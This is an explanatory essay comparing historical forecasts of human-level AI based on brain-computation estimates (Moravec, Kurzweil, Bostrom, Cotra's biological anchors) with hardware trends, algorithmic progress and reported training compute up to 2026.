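
Kurzweil's 1999 forecast comes from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

| | Brain figure, operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| | | $1,000 computer | by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
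| | 10¹⁷ | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | supercomputer | about 2010 |
| | | $1,000 computer | about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | supercomputer | about 2010 |
| | | $1,000 computer | about 2020 |

Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing capacity tenfold, yet his date for a $1,000 machine that could match it moved slightly earlier. In 1988 he assumed that computing per dollar grows a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubles every two years. By 1998 he thought the doubling time had shrunk to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months since. Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's capacity were 100 to 200 times Moravec's, but his dates were no later because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

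The choice of machine matters as much. A $10 million computer costs 10,000 times as much as a $1,000 one, a difference of 13.3 doublings, or 13 to 27 years at one to two years per doubling. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate of the brain's capacity, but he preferred the cheap machine because he saw no sense in using a $20 million computer to produce one artificial person when millions of real people were available. Bostrom used the fastest supercomputer instead, and allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as powerful.

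### How far a tenfold error moves the date

Bostrom pointed out that raising his upper estimate of the brain's computing capacity tenfold would delay the arrival of matching hardware by only three to five years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, and he assumed that each doubling takes 12 to 18 months. The table extends the calculation to slower growth and to Carlsmith's full range.

| Growth in computing per dollar | Delay if the brain figure is 10 times higher | Delay from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
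|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| Doubling every 18 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every 2 years | 6.6 years | 27 years |
| 1.3 times a year | 8.8 years | 35 years |

This made the forecasts look more reliable than the brain estimates behind them. But the date is insensitive to the brain estimate only because computing capacity grows fast, and an error in the assumed growth rate accumulates with every doubling. Computers were 16 doublings short of Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's capacity, so assuming 18 months per doubling instead of 12 delayed the date by eight years, more than a tenfold increase in the brain estimate would have. He thought extrapolating past growth had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

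The last row of the table is closest to recent experience. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the current improvement in computing per dollar at a factor of 1.3 a year. At that rate a doubling takes 2.6 years, so uncertainty about the brain's capacity shifts the estimated date much more than it did in Bostrom's calculation.

### What the hardware actually did

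The supercomputer forecasts were fairly accurate. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a 10¹³ FLOP/s machine from 1,100 Apple computers for $5.2 million, so Moravec's 1988 forecast for a $10 million machine came true years early. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005 and its Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, both within the periods Bostrom had forecast. Kurzweil's forecast was slightly too early, as the fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011 and 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013.

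A graphics card is the closest thing to check for a $1,000 machine. The card prices used here are the manufacturer's launch prices and exclude the rest of the computer.

| Nvidia card | Launch | Price | FLOP/s, 32-bit | FLOP/s per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 4.3 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 5080 | 2025 | $999 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹³ |

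Hardware that matched Moravec's 1988 figure of 10¹³ was therefore on sale for under $1,000 by 2017, thirteen years before his deadline. The RTX 5080 reaches only half his 1998 figure of 10¹⁴ with 32-bit numbers, but it reaches about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ with the 16-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the forecast of the 2020s was about right. Since Moravec counted instructions rather than FLOPs, a factor of two either way matters little.

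Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was clearly wrong. In 2025, $1,000 bought about a fortieth of the forecast 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, measured at 16-bit precision. Even with 4-bit numbers, the card reaches only a tenth of that figure. If 16-bit performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, it would reach 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for $1,000 in about 2040. The doubling time had lengthened instead of shrinking, and the table shows that 32-bit computing per dollar grew 3.5-fold in eight years.

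Memory fell much further behind. Moravec expected a machine with the brain's abilities to need 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, because computers had always had roughly that ratio. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, about a six-thousandth of that, so his forecast came true for arithmetic but not for the complete computer he described.

### Hardware is not software

None of these machines could think when they were switched on. Critics had said all along that a fast enough computer is useless without the right program, and that nobody could predict from chip prices when that program would arrive. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2000 that software was not improving along with hardware and was, if anything, becoming more bloated and brittle.

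Moravec's main reply was that slow computers had held AI back. Many researchers scoffed at his dates and found a few centuries more believable, but he thought their experience came from machines no more powerful than an insect. He compared human skills to a landscape being flooded by growing computer power. The water had covered arithmetic and memorization, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would reach the peaks of social interaction and movement in about another half century. He also expected learning programs to take over more of programmers' work, because larger programs have too many settings to adjust by hand.

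Kurzweil accepted that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he estimated separately when the software would be ready. He expected people to have good working models of the whole brain by the late 2020s, because scanners were rapidly getting sharper and researchers had already modeled several regions. To those who thought the brain too complicated to copy, he replied that its design has to fit in the genome, which holds about 800 megabytes, or perhaps 30 to 100 without the repetition. The genome's size limits how long a description of a newborn brain can be, but it is little evidence of how hard that description is to find. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people knew them for centuries before anyone wrote a good chess program.

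Bostrom made a similar case for learning. In newborn ferrets, brain tissue that normally handles sound became sensitive to visual features after surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to it. He concluded that the cortex probably relies on a few general learning rules rather than a separate inborn design for each skill. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough to copy the principles in about fifteen years, by 2012.

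The image-recognition network AlexNet started the boom in neural networks in 2012, by a different route from the one Bostrom expected. He had written that backpropagation, the usual method of training such networks, was biologically unrealistic and worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. AlexNet had 650,000 and used backpropagation. Its designers needed fast graphics chips and more than a million labeled pictures, rather than a discovery about the brain. That supports Moravec's claim that slow computers had kept researchers from seeing what learning could do, and weakens Kurzweil's and Bostrom's view that the software would come from neuroscience.

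AlexNet also shows what the classic forecasts left out. A network has to learn before it is of any use, and learning takes far more computation than a second or two of running. Moravec saw part of this in 1998. He imagined factories with computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's, which would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot. If the robot has 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a year's work by such a factory computer comes to

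1,000 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ instructions.

He did not work out this total or use it to set a date. The total also undermines his reason for waiting for $1,000 machines, because an expensive computer makes sense if it produces a program that millions of customers can use, rather than just one artificial person.

### Cotra's change from running to training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, redid the forecast using training compute. Her draft report, which she explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), estimates when people will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to the research group Epoch AI, Cotra treated the brain as a proof of concept and asked how much computing it had taken to "train" one, a question with several possible answers.

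The simplest counts what a single brain does while growing up. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, gives

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so 10²⁴ was almost within reach. Cotra thought more would be needed, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped and machines learned much less efficiently than children. Her median estimate for this approach was about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods.

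At the other extreme, engineers might have to repeat the work of evolution. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ animals had been alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10⁴ FLOP/s, for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Larger animals are so much rarer that she could ignore them. The result covers only the animals' brains, not the computing needed to simulate the world they lived in.

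Cotra gave most of the weight to three estimates in between, which assume an artificial neural network that uses about as much computing as a brain when it runs. The training compute is the computing per second of experience multiplied by the number of seconds of experience needed. Cotra estimated that number from how much more data existing networks need as they grow. A network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10¹⁵ one-second examples takes 10³¹ FLOP to train.

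The three estimates differ in how long the network must act before its performance can be judged. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, while running a company may take years to judge. Cotra considered periods of up to 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years. Each limit is a thousand times longer than the one before, so the requirement rises from about 10³¹ to 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP. A further estimate based the number of parameters on the size of the genome.

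She gave 65 percent of the weight to these three, 10 percent each to evolution and the genome, and 5 percent to a single lifetime. The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all of these estimates were too low. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, notes on his blog Cold Takes that the neural-network estimates largely determine the combined result.

The other half of the model was a forecast of what people could afford. Cotra projected the price of computing, how much someone would spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. The two halves together gave a median date in the early 2050s.

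### The parameter that moved the date

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown (2020). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed that the requirement for a transformative model would halve more slowly, every two to three and a half years depending on the estimate. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but could not test improvements on a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need progress in vision, language and movement at the same time.

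Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the model's median forward from 2053 to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports John Crox's 2025 comparison of the assumptions with what had happened. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold.

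Faster algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. The forecasters put it at 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch's figure is threefold. That is a factor of 2.3 out of a total gap of a factor of 3. Much of the rest came from companies running each training job for longer, which neither forecaster had included.

The table shows how this changes the time needed to get from GPT-3 to each of Cotra's requirements if growth stays constant. Her own dates are later than the slow column implies because she expected growth to slow once spending had reached a large share of the economy.

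| What the estimate copies | FLOP, with 2020 methods | Years at 3.6-fold | Years at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ | 1 | less than 1 |
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 8 | 4 |
| Brain-sized network, up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 13 | 7 |
| Brain-sized network, up to 12 days | 10³⁴ | 19 | 10 |
| Brain-sized network, up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 24 | 13 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 31 | 17 |

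At the faster rate, a 10¹⁷-fold difference in the requirement changes the date by less than two decades. The middle estimate falls in about 2030, the same year Crox got by putting Epoch's figures into Davidson's model. Alexander thinks the most plausible estimate was the one based on a brain-sized network working on tasks of hours to days, and reports that dropping all the others would hardly have changed Cotra's result.

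The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, machines eventually reach even the evolution figure. Alexander replies that a forecast can depend on an assumption and still be useful for turning it into a date, but he agrees with the broader complaint that one or two poorly researched inputs determined the answer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had entered the price trend and algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. The forecast therefore looked more certain than it was, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many people now expect.

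### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that although a brain runs on about 20 watts, the date when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because brains and computers use power so differently. He thought the same was true of computation, because how much a machine needs depends on what its designers know. Since nobody yet knew how to build human-level AI, the brain's figure could be too high or too low by an enormous factor.

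Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains why the direction of the error is unclear. Human designers might do better than the blind chance of evolution, or worse, since much of biology is still beyond human technology. Yudkowsky added that Moravec had already made this kind of forecast in 1988. He was also suspicious of Cotra's median because it was about thirty years away, as predictions of AI had often been. He expected AI to come sooner, because if existing methods would not produce it until the 2050s, researchers would probably find new ones first.

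Karnofsky replied that the method is better at setting limits than at naming a year. He argued that if brute-force training with a given amount of computing would be enough, progress should come not much later than that computing becomes available, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable defense of part of the model, but it doesn't support treating the median as a best guess. It also assumes that one of Cotra's computing requirements is enough, which was the point in dispute.

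The comparison with watts is also a weaker objection than it looks. By 2020 researchers had shown that language models improve predictably as training compute grows, and nobody had found a similar trend for power consumption. Given the compute trend, the brain is needed only as a rough guide to how far along it to look. Alexander argues that the trend has mostly held, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026. On that reading, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but this was because existing methods succeeded sooner than Cotra forecast, not because new ones replaced them.

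### A case for much higher requirements

In a 2023 paper, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued the opposite, putting the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. They listed ten things that would all have to happen and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4 percent. They gave 60 percent to finding the algorithms, 40 percent to finding a way for machines to learn faster than people, and 60 percent to building cheap, capable robots. Other conditions covered chip production and the absence of war, regulation or depression severe enough to derail progress.

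The lowest of the ten probabilities, 16 percent, was for running a machine equivalent to a person for less than $25 an hour. That figure assumed the machine would need considerably more than Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In 2025 customers could rent an Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, for $2 to $3 an hour, so $25 an hour bought roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The date therefore depends heavily on the brain estimate. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the price was already low enough in 2025, but if the machine needs 10²⁰, the price of computing has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes 35 years if it falls 1.3-fold a year.

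Their total is harder to defend than their doubts about cost. Ten conditions with an 80 percent chance each would still give only 11 percent, so a long list produces a low total almost regardless of what is on it. The probabilities are supposed to be conditional on one another, but it is easy to forget that a world that had found the algorithms and made them cheap would have strong reasons to build the chips and robots too. The cost argument also depends on copying the brain's computation. It would not apply to a program that got the same result with less computation, and algorithms were improving much faster than hardware.

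### What the models of 2026 used

Evidence about actual training runs is scarce because companies usually keep the figures secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, is an exception. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was proposing ways for companies to limit the pace of AI development. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

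That is up to 100 times the unadjusted lifetime figure and less than a hundredth of the adjusted one. It is at most about 300 times what GPT-3 used, so computing for these models had grown no more than 2.6-fold a year since 2020. But Cotra's requirements assume 2020 methods, so to compare them with a 2026 model, we need to know how much algorithms had improved since then.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that capability follows

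*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain from more computing and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The answer depends heavily on *k*, the yearly improvement factor. The Llama 2 models gave an estimate of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models gave 20, with an overall range from 1 to 50. Six years of progress raises *k* to the sixth power, so the fivefold difference between the two Llama estimates becomes a factor of more than 15,000. The table converts a 2026 model's 10²⁶ FLOP into the amount that would have been needed with 2020 methods.

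| Improvement in algorithms | Per year | Equivalent FLOP in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of Cotra's assumptions | 1.3-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Hernandez and Brown, for pictures | 1.7-fold | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch's figure in Crox's comparison | 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50-fold | 2 × 10³⁶ |

On the central estimate, the best models of 2026 had used about half of what Cotra thought a brain-sized network would need for short tasks. On the highest estimate, they had passed her requirement for tasks of several days. By December 2026, AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although they did not yet match people at every kind of work. This fits her framework fairly well, but the range of estimates is so wide that many other outcomes would have fitted too.

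A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computing that an LSTM did to reach a modest accuracy in predicting text, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher accuracy. If the gain grows with scale, a test that retrains small networks to match AlexNet will miss much of the progress at the frontier. Alexander similarly attributes Cotra's error to measuring an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the savings.

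Some progress comes after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further by rewarding good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text before this step but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Likewise, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had been better at prediction. The companies used different data and test settings, so comparisons between them are rough, but within each company, how well a model predicted text was a poor guide to its capability ranking.

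Kaplan's account also supports Yudkowsky more than Alexander's did. Alexander wrote that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that what designers know matters more than how much computing they can buy. Kaplan and Alexander disagree less than it seems, because a company also needs computers to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the model of a steady trend in computing, with algorithms as a modest correction, gave algorithms too little weight.

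### Which forecasts came close

Moravec's 1998 date has held up best among the classic forecasts. He predicted that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, and the decade brought both that much arithmetic for about $1,000 and machines that can hold a conversation. But his retina calculation did not predict that $1,000 of hardware would lead to these machines. The leading models run in data centers on chips that cost far more than $1,000, and his date did not account for the computing used to train them. He was right for the broader reason that learning programs would do much more once researchers could give them far more computing.

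Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet on it against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but the bet requires two-hour interviews with each candidate, so the shorter test does not settle it. Whoever wins, $1,000 computers had not reached his estimate of the brain's computing capacity by the date he predicted, and the successful programs were not developed by scanning brains.

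Bostrom's hardware dates were correct, but in a 2008 postscript he explained that he had only outlined the case for superintelligence in the first third of the century, and he gave it less than a 50 percent chance by 2033. Cotra's date of the early 2050s now looks late to most people in the debate, though it has not yet failed as Kurzweil's hardware date did. Corrected for growth, her model points to about 2030. Crox made that correction with data from the years Cotra had been trying to predict, so the new date is a new forecast and doesn't show that the old one was right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose deadline is 2043, could also still be right, but only if computing requirements stop falling well before machines can do what a person can.
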